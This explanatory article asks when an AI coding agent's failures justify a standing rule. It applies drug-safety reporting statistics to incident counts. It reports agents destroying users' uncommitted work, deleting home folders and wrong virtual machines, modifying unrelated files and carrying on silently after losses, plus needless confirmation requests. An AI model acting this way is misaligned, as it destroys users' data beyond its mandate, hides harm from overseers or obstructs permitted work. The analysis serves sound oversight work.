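# How Much Evidence Should Turn an AI Agent's Failure into a Standing Rule?

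## What it means to turn a failure into a standing rule

An AI agent is a program in which a language model takes actions, such as editing files, running commands and sending messages, often over dozens of steps. When an agent makes a mistake, the people in charge can add a lasting instruction or safeguard against it, or they can repair the damage and leave the agent as it was. The decision may be about a single line in a programmer's text file or about an AI company's document that covers every copy of its model.

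Suppose a company sells a coding agent that runs 20,000 sessions a day. A user asks it to tidy up a project and get the tests passing. The user has two hours of uncommitted edits, so git, the program that keeps the project's history, has no copy of them. The agent concludes that the half-finished edits are breaking the tests, runs a command that erases them by restoring the last committed version, and reports that the tests pass. The user complains, and the team searches its logs and finds that something like this happens about once in a thousand sessions, or 20 times a day. An engineer proposes adding "never delete files without asking" to the agent's instructions.

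A colleague objects that the new line would make the agent stop to ask some 6,700 times a day, more than 300 times for each loss of work. The agent deletes files in about a third of its sessions, and it is nearly always right to, because it is clearing away temporary files and old build output. The colleague adds that the command that destroyed the edits did not, strictly, delete a file. It replaced the file with an older version, so an agent that read the new line literally could run the same command again.

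Similar failures have happened to real teams. In *Cursor agent just delete my changes by "git restore" in sandbox*, a thread on the coding agent Cursor's forum, a user described almost exactly this loss. The company called it a known issue and suggested three workarounds, including a written rule against destructive git commands, with the warning "It's not a guarantee". In July 2026, Techzine reported that developers had seen OpenAI's newest model delete files and even production databases. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the team behind OpenAI's coding agent Codex, wrote of "a handful of reports". In the statement that Willison (2026) reproduces, Sottiaux traced most of them to sessions in which the user had given the agent full access with no protective layer, and the model mistakenly deleted the user's home folder while setting up a temporary one. OpenAI said such deletions were extremely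 rare and should not happen at all, according to The Decoder, and the harm was serious enough that a handful of reports was sufficient reason to act.

### The basic terms

Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, call a program an agent when its language model chooses which tools to use and then works from the results. An agent's single pass through a task is called a run, or a session when a user takes part.

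A failure is something the agent does in a run that its user or maker would have objected to, even if it doesn't stop the task. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their task, found that agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management tasks, often while the work appeared complete.

A report is one recorded observation of a failure, whether it comes from a user, an employee, a log or an automatic monitor. One failure can produce several reports. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists four reports of one event on July 10, 2026, when Codex deleted much of a developer's home folder. Other failures go unreported because nobody notices them. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it had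 carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Some reports are also false. Wang and colleagues checked 253 incident records against the most detailed source they could open and had to correct 76. One headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and attributed the deletion to human error.

A standing rule is a constraint that applies to all later runs within its scope, which may be one project, one product or every user of a model. Promotion is the step that turns an observed failure into such a rule. Practitioners already use the term. In *Turn Feedback Into Guidance*, joshka advises programmers to turn repeated corrections into durable guidance, leave out one-off feedback, and "generalize the repeated failure mode before promotion", but does not specify how many repetitions are needed.

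### Where a rule can live

The same constraint can sit in several places. Roughly from the cheapest to reverse to the hardest, they are:

1. An instruction file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which a coding agent reads at the start of each session. Anyone who can edit the project can add a line, and deleting the line undoes it by the next session.
2. A system prompt, the text that a company or developer places ahead of every conversation. An edit is nearly as quick but reaches everyone who uses the product. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model behind the July deletions, covers a policy on when the model must ask before it acts on a computer. OpenAI keeps that policy in the system message, partly so that it can change it rapidly.
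3. An automatic check or permission: code outside the model that blocks an action or holds it until the user approves. It works whether or not the model pays attention, but changing it takes a software release, and users arrange their work around it. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), Codex by default runs in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that confines its edits to the current project. That protects a home folder. It does nothing for uncommitted edits inside the project.
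4. A behaviour document, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, which sets out in public how a model should behave. In OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company explains that any employee can propose a change and that a broad group from across the company approves it. Withdrawing a clause means going through that again, in view of everyone who relied on it. A new clause may also wait for its effect, since training can lag behind the text.
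5. Training, which changes the model itself. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI simulated a user who made conflicting edits while the agent worked, and rewarded the model when it left those edits alone. Afterwards there is no line to delete. Undoing the lesson takes more training.

The order is only rough, since a user can switch off a permission with one click. Teams also use several places at once. OpenAI used both training and extra prompting to prevent lost edits with GPT-5.3-Codex. For GPT-5.6 it dropped the extra cautious prompting and relied on training, and the new model scored slightly below GPT-5.5 at avoiding overwrites. According to Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models*, the company's measures after the July deletions included an instruction, stricter checks on risky deletion commands and further training. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*,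 a review of user complaints, shows why a team might want such a mix. Codex sometimes deleted and re-created a file when an edit failed to apply, which is harmless unless something interrupts it halfway. The team planned a mitigation within a week and left the full fix to future models.

### Two ways to be wrong

A team can err by adding a rule and by not adding one.

| | A rule would prevent later failures | The failure would not return, or the rule would not prevent it |
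|---|---|---|
| The team adds the rule | Justified promotion | False promotion |
| The team adds no rule, or adds it late | Missed promotion | Justified restraint |

False promotion includes adopting a rule that doesn't prevent the failure, as well as overreacting to a fluke. For example, "never delete files without asking" would count if agents kept restoring old versions over new work, however real and frequent the failure. Even a clear rule may not work. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, the prompt forbade simulated workers from messaging one another, but 39 of the 50 who lacked a key they needed posted on a shared board anyway. Useless rules usually do some harm, too. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026), a rules file cut one coding agent's pass rate on hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, though three other agents' pass rates barely changed.

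When a failure should become a standing rule but doesn't, the harm is whatever the failure destroys in the meantime. In Zhong and colleagues' study, 40% of the cases with a known outcome involved data that nobody could fully recover.

To see how the two errors trade off, a team needs two numbers. One is the denominator, the number of runs in which the failure could have happened. Zhong and colleagues counted 97 reports about the coding agent Claude Code and 61 about Codex, but without the number of sessions each agent ran, we can't tell from those counts which is safer. The choice of denominator also matters. If only one session in five in the invented case begins with uncommitted work, then a failure that occurs once in a thousand sessions occurs once in 200 of the sessions with uncommitted work to lose.

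The background rate is how often the same event happens without the suspected cause. For example, work also disappears because users mistype commands. Wang and colleagues measured a background rate directly by rebuilding reported incidents offline, each with a twin that lacked only the hazard the report had blamed. Five current models repeated the reported harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the hazard and in at most 1% without it. When the suspected cause is a new model, its predecessor can supply the comparison. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, puts the rate of destructive behaviour in OpenAI's internal simulations at 0.019% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest model of that family, and 0.003% for GPT-5.5. The rate rose about sixfold but was still only about one in 5,000.

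Suppose the invented team does not yet know whether its agent is at fault. If it is, work vanishes in one session in 1,000. If it is not, work vanishes only at a background rate of one in 10,000, and no rule for the agent will help. The team reads 3,000 sessions, which we assume are independent, so it should find three cases on average if the agent is at fault and 0.3 if it is not. If the team adds a rule after a single case, it has a 26% chance of adding one when the agent is not at fault (false promotion) and a 5% chance of failing to add one when the agent is (missed promotion). Requiring three cases from the same 3,000 sessions lowers the chance of false promotion to 0.4% but raises the chance of missed promotion to 42%.

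More evidence reduces both errors. With 30,000 sessions and a threshold of 12 cases, the chance of each error falls below one in 10,000. But if the agent is at fault, about 30 people lose their work in those sessions, and their losses are the evidence. Drug-safety monitors face the same problem when patients report side effects, and they have numerical thresholds for handling it.

### Why language-model agents make the question hard

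Ordinary software mostly fails the same way again when given the same input, but agents often do not. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) ran each of six agent set-ups ten times on a standard set of programming tasks. The score from a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, and some variation remained even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make a model always pick its most likely next word. Scores on a single task can vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on office software, the model Qwen scored 0.80 on one attempt at an expense-reimbursement task and 0.10 on another.

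The same holds for breaking rules. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one task, with the same written rules about which data the agent could use. Ten of the 312 runs broke those rules. Someone who watched a single run would most likely have seen no problem, but might have called for a new constraint if it was one of the ten. So one clean run after a failure does not show that the agent is reliable or, if a rule was added, that the rule works. In the invented case, a tester could run 100 ordinary sessions and still have a 90% chance of seeing no lost work.

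Evidence about one model is weak evidence about the next, and new models arrive quickly. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex on December 18, 2025, according to its *Addendum to GPT‑5.2 System Card* (2025), and GPT-5.3-Codex seven weeks later. GPT-5.6 came in July 2026, and GPT-6 Astra has since followed. If convincing evidence of a failure takes six months to gather, the model that failed may no longer be in use. Its successor may be more or less prone to the same kind of failure. GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. In one internal case, it could not find three virtual machines that a user had told it to delete, so it wiped three others, one of which may have held uncommitted work. But in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, OpenAI counted roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra as for Sol. Wang and colleagues found 23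 rebuilt incidents that an older or weaker model repeated but none of their five current models did in the main runs. A rule against one of those mistakes may now be unnecessary. OpenAI has described a similar case, a line in the Model Spec that told earlier models to show their work before answering hard calculations. Newer models learn to do this in training.

Finally, one rule reaches every user at once. A line in a system prompt changes all 20,000 of the invented company's daily sessions, whereas a manager who tells an employee to ask before deleting things changes the habits of one person, who soon learns when asking is unnecessary. The sessions affected include those of people who left the agent to work overnight and return to find it waiting for an answer. OpenAI treats needless requests for confirmation as a form of misbehaviour and tests for them. Too many questions can also undo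 the protection, because some users switch on automatic approval to escape hundreds of prompts in a session. In 80 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, actions had gone through on automatic approval. Partly for such reasons, OpenAI's Model Spec, as the company described it in March 2026, has few hard rules and makes most of the rest defaults, which a user or developer can override.

### The steps of the decision

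1. Count the failures: settle what counts as one observation, and out of how many runs.
2. Compare the count with the background rate, to see whether it deserves investigation.
3. Run the agent again from the situation in which it failed, and monitor live use, to learn whether the failure returns.
4. Weigh the harm against the cost of a rule, and decide whether one case is enough.
5. Find the cause, and with it the remedy, which may not be a rule.
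6. Write the rule and choose where it will live, whether a person drafts it or the agent does.
7. Test the rule, and remove it once it no longer earns its place.

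## Counting failures: what is one observation, and out of how many?

The invented team has to define a loss before it can judge whether 20 a day is a lot, because that figure depends on what it searched for. If it had looked only for deleted files, it would have missed the restore command that destroyed the user's edits. If it had counted every complaint about missing work, it would have counted some people twice and blamed the agent for commands that users had mistyped.

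### What counts as a case

Epidemiologists start with a case definition, a written test for which events to count. The team might define a case as "the agent, without being asked, ran a command that destroyed work the user had not committed". This definition includes the restore command but excludes cases where users ran it themselves. It leaves open whether to count cases where the user recovers the edits from the editor's history or stops the agent just in time.

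*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows that public definitions differ on whether to include such near misses. The OECD's definition requires actual harm, and the EU AI Act's definition of a "serious incident" mostly does too. The AI Incident Database also accepts "near harm". California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, covers some deception by a model before anyone is hurt. The simplest course for an agent team is to count near misses in a separate column. They can reveal a problem before anyone loses work, but adding them to the losses would make the agent look more destructive than it is.

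A definition is only useful if two people who apply it to the same records get roughly the same answer. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) checked this for a collection of 9,001 AI incidents, using a language model to apply coding rules written in advance. On 100 incidents, the model and a human coder reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A second model agreed closely with the first about the kind of harm (0.88 to 0.90 over three runs) but less consistently about which organisation had deployed the system (0.66 to 0.84). An agent team may likewise agree more readily that work disappeared than on who was responsible. The team should also write its definition before it counts, because someone who has just read an upsetting complaint can easily write the definition to fit it.

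### Duplicates and shared causes

Drug-safety agencies have long received multiple reports of the same event. A patient and a doctor may both report one reaction, or a follow-up letter may be entered as a new case. *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics* (Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,297 reports that US Food and Drug Administration staff had gathered for 12 safety reviews. It classed 901 (39%) as duplicates, which together described only 237 events. The full set covered 1,633 events, so the raw count was 41% too high. No single discount would have corrected the count in every review, because the share of duplicates ranged from 0% to 94%.

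Duplicates can be hard to recognise. Only 16% of the duplicate sets agreed on all seven details that Janiczak and colleagues compared, such as the patient's age and the suspected drugs. Conversely, Barrett, Erlanson and colleagues (2026) note in *A Scalable Predictive Modeling Approach to Duplicate Detection in Pharmacovigilance* that near-identical reports can describe different people, especially when a vaccination campaign treats many similar patients at once. Their detector, built for the World Health Organization's database, gives more weight to a match on a rare drug than to a match on paracetamol. Even so, only 54% of the pairs of drug reports it flagged were true duplicates, compared with 92% for vaccines. An agent team can recognise duplicates more easily if it attaches a session number to every complaint, but forum posts and news stories seldom include one.

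Even after duplicates are removed, separate events may still share a cause. *Tracking Outages*, a chapter of Google's handbook on running large services, describes how one network failure sets off alarms in every team whose service depends on the network. Google's engineers group these alerts into incidents and track the number of each separately. Suppose a storage service fails for an hour, and in ten sessions the agent responds to the failed edits by restoring old files. Ten people lose work, and all ten losses count toward the total harm. But they count as one observation when estimating how often this will happen in future, because none of them would have occurred without that outage. They are better evidence of what the agent does during an outage. The same caution applies to failures that share a user, a project or a faulty software update. Sharing a model is no reason to merge sessions,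 because the team wants to measure the model's own tendency.

Partial dependence is more common than a single shared cause. Some users leave work uncommitted all the time, so if one of their sessions goes wrong, their others are more likely to as well. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of sessions per user and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of two sessions by the same user. Dividing the number of sessions by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent sessions. The earlier calculation assumed that all 3,000 sessions were independent. If they came from 300 users with ten sessions each, and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9, and the 3,000 sessions would provide only as much information as about 1,580 independent ones.

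Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022) proposes that the AI Incident Database file each repeat as a numbered "variant" under the first incident that shares similar factors. A team that does the same can avoid choosing, because its record shows both how many kinds of failure have occurred and how often each has recurred.

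### How wide to draw the category

Whether a failure recurs depends on what the team counts as the same failure. A category as broad as "the agent did something the user didn't want" occurs every day, and no single rule could prevent it. If the description is as narrow as "the agent restored an old file in a Python project with three failing tests on a Tuesday", the failure may never happen again. Google's outage tracker lets teams choose how specifically to label causes, so one team can record a network fault while another records whether it was a switch or a cable.

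The choice can change a result a lot. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies' filings to US investors had mentioned the kind of risk behind each of 1,901 incidents. When they sorted risks into 24 types, half of the incidents had no match in the filings from before or after the event. The unmatched share fell to 42% with seven broad types, and to 26% when any mention of harm from AI counted as a match.

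A team deciding on a rule can sensibly count together the failures that one remedy would prevent. Deleting a file and overwriting it with an old version look different in a log, but an instruction to save a copy first would address both, so they belong in the same count. False reports of passing tests need a different remedy and so a separate count, even when they occur in the same session.

Software can do the grouping by comparing descriptions, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *DeepEdu-F*, did. They were building a tutoring agent for Vietnamese schools that keeps a written list of lessons from its mistakes. In a run of 500 tasks from Formula, a test of financial reasoning, it failed 142 times, and the researchers verified each failure against the correct answer. They joined the description of each error to a diagnosis of its cause and converted the text into an embedding, a list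 of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Two failures counted as related if the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which has a maximum of 1, exceeded 0.8. For each failure they then counted the related ones that came later:

| Later related failures | Failures (of 142) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 115 | 81.0% |
| At least five | 73 | 51.4% |
| At least twenty | 17 | 12.0% |

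This is good evidence that the agent's errors kept sounding alike even as it added lessons, but weaker evidence that they had the same cause. All the tasks came from one narrow field, where even unrelated mistakes are likely to share vocabulary. Janiczak and colleagues ran into this problem with drug reports. Across all their reviews, a similarity cut-off of 0.72 flagged 96% of duplicates and 6% of other pairs. Within a single review, where the reports concerned the same drug and reaction, a stricter cut-off of 0.76 flagged 92% of duplicates but also 30% of other pairs. They used a different embedding model and were looking for duplicates rather than related cases, so their numbers don't apply to the 0.8 cut-off. But they show why a team should test its cut-off on pairs from its own field that people have already judged.

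The 81.0% is also weaker evidence of real clusters than it looks, because each failure had on average about 70 later ones to match. If unrelated pairs passed the cut-off just 4% of the time, independently of one another, about 82% of failures would have at least one later "relative" by chance. The other two figures are harder to explain by chance, since on the same assumption only about 23% of failures would have five or more relatives, and almost none would have twenty. The smallest of the three percentages is therefore the best evidence for real clusters.

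The last failure in any series has no later relative, so the remaining 27 failures include the end of every recurring series and are not all one-offs. The 142 failures therefore form at most 27 linked groups, and a team that reviewed them by group would have far fewer candidate rules to consider.

### The number of runs

Google's chapter gives the example of an engineer saying, "That's the third time this week". Three times in a week is an improvement if the fault used to occur five times a day, but worse if it used to occur five times a month. The comparison requires the denominator as well as the count.

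The right denominator depends on what the team wants to know. To predict tomorrow's losses, it can use all sessions. To compare two models, it should use only sessions with uncommitted work to lose, which were one in five in the invented case. If a change in customers raised that share to two in five, losses would double to one in 500 sessions even though the agent behaved exactly as before. A team that looked only at the overall rate might wrongly conclude that the agent had gotten worse and write a rule in response.

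An overall rate can hide where a problem is concentrated. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and academic researchers, examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, value judgments or actions. The most common severe form of potential distortion appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, but rates were substantially higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. A rule limited to those subjects could address the problem there without affecting people who want help with code.

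Dividing by exposure doesn't correct for changes in reporting. In Germany, reports of drug reactions rose from 5.6 per 10,000 patients with a prescription in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018 (Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, 2026). Medicines had probably not become twice as dangerous, since the rate for serious reactions stayed at about three per 10,000 and nearly all the growth came from consumers reporting minor ones. Dubrall and colleagues think the most likely reason is that drug companies were newly required to forward such reports. An AI company that adds a "report a problem" button can expect a similar jump.

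### What voluntary reports miss and exaggerate

Most people who could report a problem don't. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, collected 37 studies that had searched intensively for drug reactions and then checked how many had reached the official reporting system. In the median study, 94% had not, or about 17 reactions for every report. In the middle half of the studies, the unreported share ranged from 82% to 98%, or from about six reactions per report to 50. That range is too wide to recover the true number by multiplying the reports by a standard factor. Dubrall and colleagues add that estimates this old are probably out of date, because reporting duties and habits have changed.

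Even severe harms often go unreported. Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 85% went unreported for specific pairs of a drug and a serious reaction. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, a review, cites a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, of which only 4% were reported to the national programme. Reporting was higher at one Australian centre, where 71.6% of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report on file. To report a lost file, a user has to notice that it is gone, suspect the agent and think that a complaint is worth the trouble. Zhong and colleagues found that agents usually carried on as if nothing had happened, which makes the loss harder to notice.

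Publicity has the opposite effect. In 2017 New Zealand moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, tracked side-effect reports as the press and then television covered patients who blamed the new version for their symptoms. The national centre received six reports a month before any coverage and 79 a month during the four months of television coverage, and then the number fell back to about its old level. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the surge to the nocebo effect, in which people feel worse because they expect to. Some of the increase may also have come from patients who already had symptoms and had only just learned where to report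 them, and we can't tell the two apart from the reports alone.

The French case was larger. After a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox came out in 2017, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects amid wide media coverage, according to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*. That was 42% of all adverse effects collected in France that year, enough to distort the report ratios that drug monitors use to spot unusual reactions.

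Publicity about an agent's failure can change what users look for and whom they blame. This differs from the nocebo effect, which has no close counterpart here because expecting an agent to delete files won't make it delete them. A viral post about a wiped folder is one observation, however many people share it, and they share it because it is extreme. It shows that the failure can happen, but not how often. The complaints that follow are not independent, since some users will check their folders for the first time and others will blame the agent for files they deleted themselves. A team can reduce this bias by counting failures by the date they occurred and by searching its logs from before the post. Without publicity, a real fault can be hard to notice, and Anthropic has had trouble telling early complaints about one from the normal variation in feedback.

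Teams still need voluntary reports. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis by Yan and colleagues in which people, rather than automatic monitors, had reported 38.3% of the generative AI cloud service incidents studied.

### Searching and sampling the logs

Logs also record failures that nobody reported, and one way to find them is to look for signs that the user is unhappy. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this with reasoning models as judges. The judges search past ChatGPT conversations for points where the user's mood gets worse, then check whether ChatGPT did anything wrong that might explain the change. They quote the evidence, score the severity from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7, and cluster the results into themes. Conversations with worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec.

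In one example, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete selected data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows, with no backup or request for confirmation. The judge could tell that ChatGPT had misread the request only because the user came back to say all the data was gone. In another case, ChatGPT ended message after message with the same offer to continue, a fault that can't be seen in any single reply.

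Knowing that violations are twice as likely when a user's mood worsens helps in deciding where to look, but it doesn't give a failure rate. Suppose mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and 2% of those contain a violation, against 1% of the rest. Then 98% of the conversations with worsening mood contain no violation, and 82% of all violations are in the other conversations. Searching by mood also misses failures that don't upset the user. Sharma and colleagues found that potentially harmful conversations received more thumbs-up ratings than the baseline, and a user who leaves an agent to work overnight expresses no mood to detect.

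OpenAI's search is also limited to users whose settings let the company use their conversations to improve its models, and these users may differ from the rest. Sheahan tested the judges against human experts on a collection with more problem cases than normal traffic. In real use, where problems are rarer, a larger share of the judges' flags will be false alarms. GPT-5 did better than the older o3, which did better than o1, and today's stronger models should do better than any of them.

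To estimate a rate, a team needs a random sample, in which every session has the same chance of selection whether or not anyone complained. The drawback is that the team must review many sessions, since even the 3,000 in the earlier calculation have a 5% chance of containing no loss. Some losses won't show in the log, because the user discovers them the next day.

A method that requires less reading combines a search with a sample. In one week the invented agent runs 140,000 sessions. The team filters for the 2,000 in which the agent ran a command that can discard uncommitted work, reads them all, and finds 110 losses. It then reads a random one in 20 of the other 138,000 sessions and finds two more. Each of those two stands for 20 losses, so the estimate for the week is 110 + 40 = 150. With only two losses in the random sample, the 95% interval runs from about 115 to 255. All of that uncertainty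 comes from the sessions the filter passed over, so the team should spend any further reading time on those.

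## How drug safety decides that reports form a signal

The invented team could estimate 150 losses a week because its logs record every session. Drug regulators have no such logs and learn about rare side effects mostly from reports sent in by doctors, patients and drug companies. They have developed numerical rules for when those reports justify an investigation. An agent team is in much the same position when it has only complaints, for instance because customers run the agent on their own machines.

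Regulators look for a signal, which the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) defines as information that suggests a new link between a medicine and an event, or a new aspect of a known link, and makes the link likely enough to be worth checking. A signal does not prove that the medicine caused the event. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* (Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes a signal from a "signal of disproportionate reporting", which is only a number that has passed a statistical cut-off, so someone still has to read the reports behind it.

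### Reports without a denominator

EudraVigilance, the EU's database, held 31.2 million reports at the end of 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). These reports covered 17.9 million cases, since one patient's case can have several follow-up reports. The US database is about as large. *Pancreatic and biliary safety signals of GLP-1 receptor agonists and tirzepatide*, a study of diabetes and weight-loss drugs, started with 21.6 million US records and kept 18.3 million after removing duplicates.

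Neither database lists the people who took a drug without having a reaction, so researchers can't calculate a reaction rate from either one alone. Prescription figures give a rough number of patients, but the number of reactions is still unknown because some go unreported.

Regulators therefore compare reports about one drug with reports about others. Suppose 2% of the reports about one drug mention hearing loss, against 0.2% of the reports about all other drugs. The rate is ten times as high for the first drug, and someone should investigate why. Statisticians call this comparison disproportionality analysis. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) explains that the other drugs provide the background rate, on the assumption that most of them do not cause the event.

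### The two-by-two table

All the usual measures start from the same four counts. Suppose the invented company has several versions of its agent in use and receives 5,000 complaints in one month. Of these, 200 concern version B, including four about deleted files. The other 4,800 concern the other versions, including ten about deleted files.

| | "Deleted files" | Other complaints | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
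| Version B | a = 4 | b = 196 | 200 |
| Other versions | c = 10 | d = 4,790 | 4,800 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of "deleted files" among version B's complaints by the same share among the other versions' complaints:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] ÷ [c / (c + d)] = (4 / 200) ÷ (10 / 4,800) = 9.6

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares, which makes little difference when the event is rare:

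ROR = (a × d) ÷ (b × c) = (4 × 4,790) ÷ (196 × 10) = 9.8

It has a convenient 95% confidence interval:

exp[ ln(ROR) ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) ]

Here the interval runs from 3.0 to 31. It is wide mainly because a is small. The four fractions under the root add up to 0.36, and 1/a contributes 0.25 of that.

A chi-squared test measures how far the table departs from what chance would produce if version and complaint were unrelated. With N for the total number of complaints, and with Yates's correction (the subtraction of N/2, which makes the test more cautious with small counts), the formula is:

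χ² = N × (|ad − bc| − N/2)² ÷ [(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] = 16.1

The information component compares the observed count, a, with an expected count, E. Version B has 200 of the 5,000 complaints, or 4%. If it were no more prone to deleting files than other versions, it should have about 4% of the 14 complaints about deleted files, so E is 0.56. The plain version of the component is log₂(a/E), which is 2.8 here. A value of 0 means reports are as frequent as expected, and each increase of 1 means the ratio of observed to expected reports doubles.

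The trouble with the plain version is that a tiny expected count makes any report look dramatic. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database, therefore uses a version that adds half a report to both counts:

IC = log₂[ (a + ½) ÷ (E + ½) ] = log₂(4.5 / 1.06) = 2.1

This adjustment, called shrinkage, pulls estimates towards "nothing unusual", strongly when the counts are small and hardly at all when they are large. The observed count in the example is 7.1 times the expected one, and the extra halves reduce that ratio to 4.2. With 400 reports against an expected 56, the ratio would stay at 7.1.

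Empirical Bayes shrinkage also shrinks the ratio of observed to expected reports, but it estimates the amount of shrinkage from the database. The method first computes the ratio for every pair of drug and event, then fits a distribution to all those ratios. Most ratios are near 1, so the fitted distribution serves as a sceptical starting belief about any new pair. It is a mixture of two gamma distributions, each with its own parameters α and β. For a pair with n reports against E expected, each part of the mixture gives an updated average of (n + α) ÷ (E + β), and the method weights the two parts by how well they fit the count. The published figure, the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), is the geometric mean of the updated distribution. With a single gamma distribution and α = β = ½, the updated average equals the ratio inside the information component. The invented team could not compute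 an EBGM from its four cells alone, because fitting the starting distribution requires data from all its versions and complaint types.

### The usual cut-offs

Each measure comes with a customary threshold, which Cutroneo and colleagues list:

| Measure | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 3 reports, PRR at least 2, chi-squared at least 4 |
| ROR | At least 3 reports (sometimes 5), lower end of the 95% interval above 1 |
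| Information component | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| EBGM | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

Evans, Waller and Davis (2001) set out the thresholds for the PRR in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation*. They worked with the British database of "Yellow Card" reports and described the three conditions as minimum criteria for a signal. Researchers still use them. For example, Hanai, Uekusa and colleagues (2026) applied all three to antibiotics in *A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents*.

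Version B passes every test in the list that the team can compute. The next table shows the results if version B had fewer complaints about deleted files but still 200 complaints in all. The last column gives the chance of getting at least that many complaints about deleted files if they made up the same share of version B's complaints as of everyone else's.

| "Deleted files" complaints, version B | PRR | Chi-squared | ROR, lower bound | Information component (lower bound) | Chance by luck |
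|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 0.01 | 0.3 | 0.7 (−3.1) | 34% |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.05 | 1.4 (−1.2) | 7% |
| 3 | 7.2 | 7.9 | 2.0 | 1.8 (−0.3) | 0.9% |
| 4 | 9.6 | 16.1 | 3.0 | 2.1 (0.3) | 0.1% |

One complaint gives a PRR above 2, although chance alone would produce at least one in about a third of months. A single complaint fails the count rule, and shrinkage lowers the information component to 0.7, with a lower bound far below 0. Two complaints just pass the ROR's lower-bound test, so a team using that test without the count rule would open an investigation. Three complaints meet Evans and colleagues' conditions but fail the information component test, and four count as a signal on all the measures.

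### What "at least three" buys

The minimum of three reports is a convention. It protects against coincidence when the expected count is well below one, as it usually is for a rare event and a new drug, but not when the expected count is high. If version B had 2,000 complaints instead of 200, the team should expect about four about deleted files, and it would receive three or more by chance 79% of the time. The count therefore makes sense only alongside a ratio or a test.

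The count rule matters most for very rare events. Suppose the other versions had only one complaint about deleted files among their 4,800. A single complaint about version B would then give a PRR of 24 and an ROR whose lower bound is 1.5. Without the count rule, that single complaint would be a statistically significant finding. Shrinkage can make the rule unnecessary, because with the extra halves, the information component's lower bound cannot rise above 0 on one or two reports, however rare the event.

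A Japanese study shows how many events the count rule can remove when the statistical test doesn't shrink estimates based on few reports. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Post-marketing safety evaluation of mirogabalin using the JADER database*, examined 463 reports about a drug for nerve pain. They found 111 kinds of event that passed both the ROR and the information component tests. Of those, 78 had fewer than three reports, so the count rule removed 70% of the list and left 33. Their version of the information component evidently did not become stricter for small counts, since the lower bound is about 1.67 below the estimate whether there were 48 reports or three. The six events that Sun and colleagues call new signals have only three to six reports each.

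Regulators treat the required number of reports as adjustable. The European Medicines Agency advises organisations that want fewer false alarms to raise this number rather than the required ratio, because a drug can cause a reaction but make it only modestly more frequent. It recommends a lower number for children, who generate fewer reports. It also notes that a smaller share of signals turn out to be real as a product ages, so different thresholds may suit different stages of its life. An agent's developers might likewise accept less evidence in the first weeks after a release.

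### How well the cut-offs work

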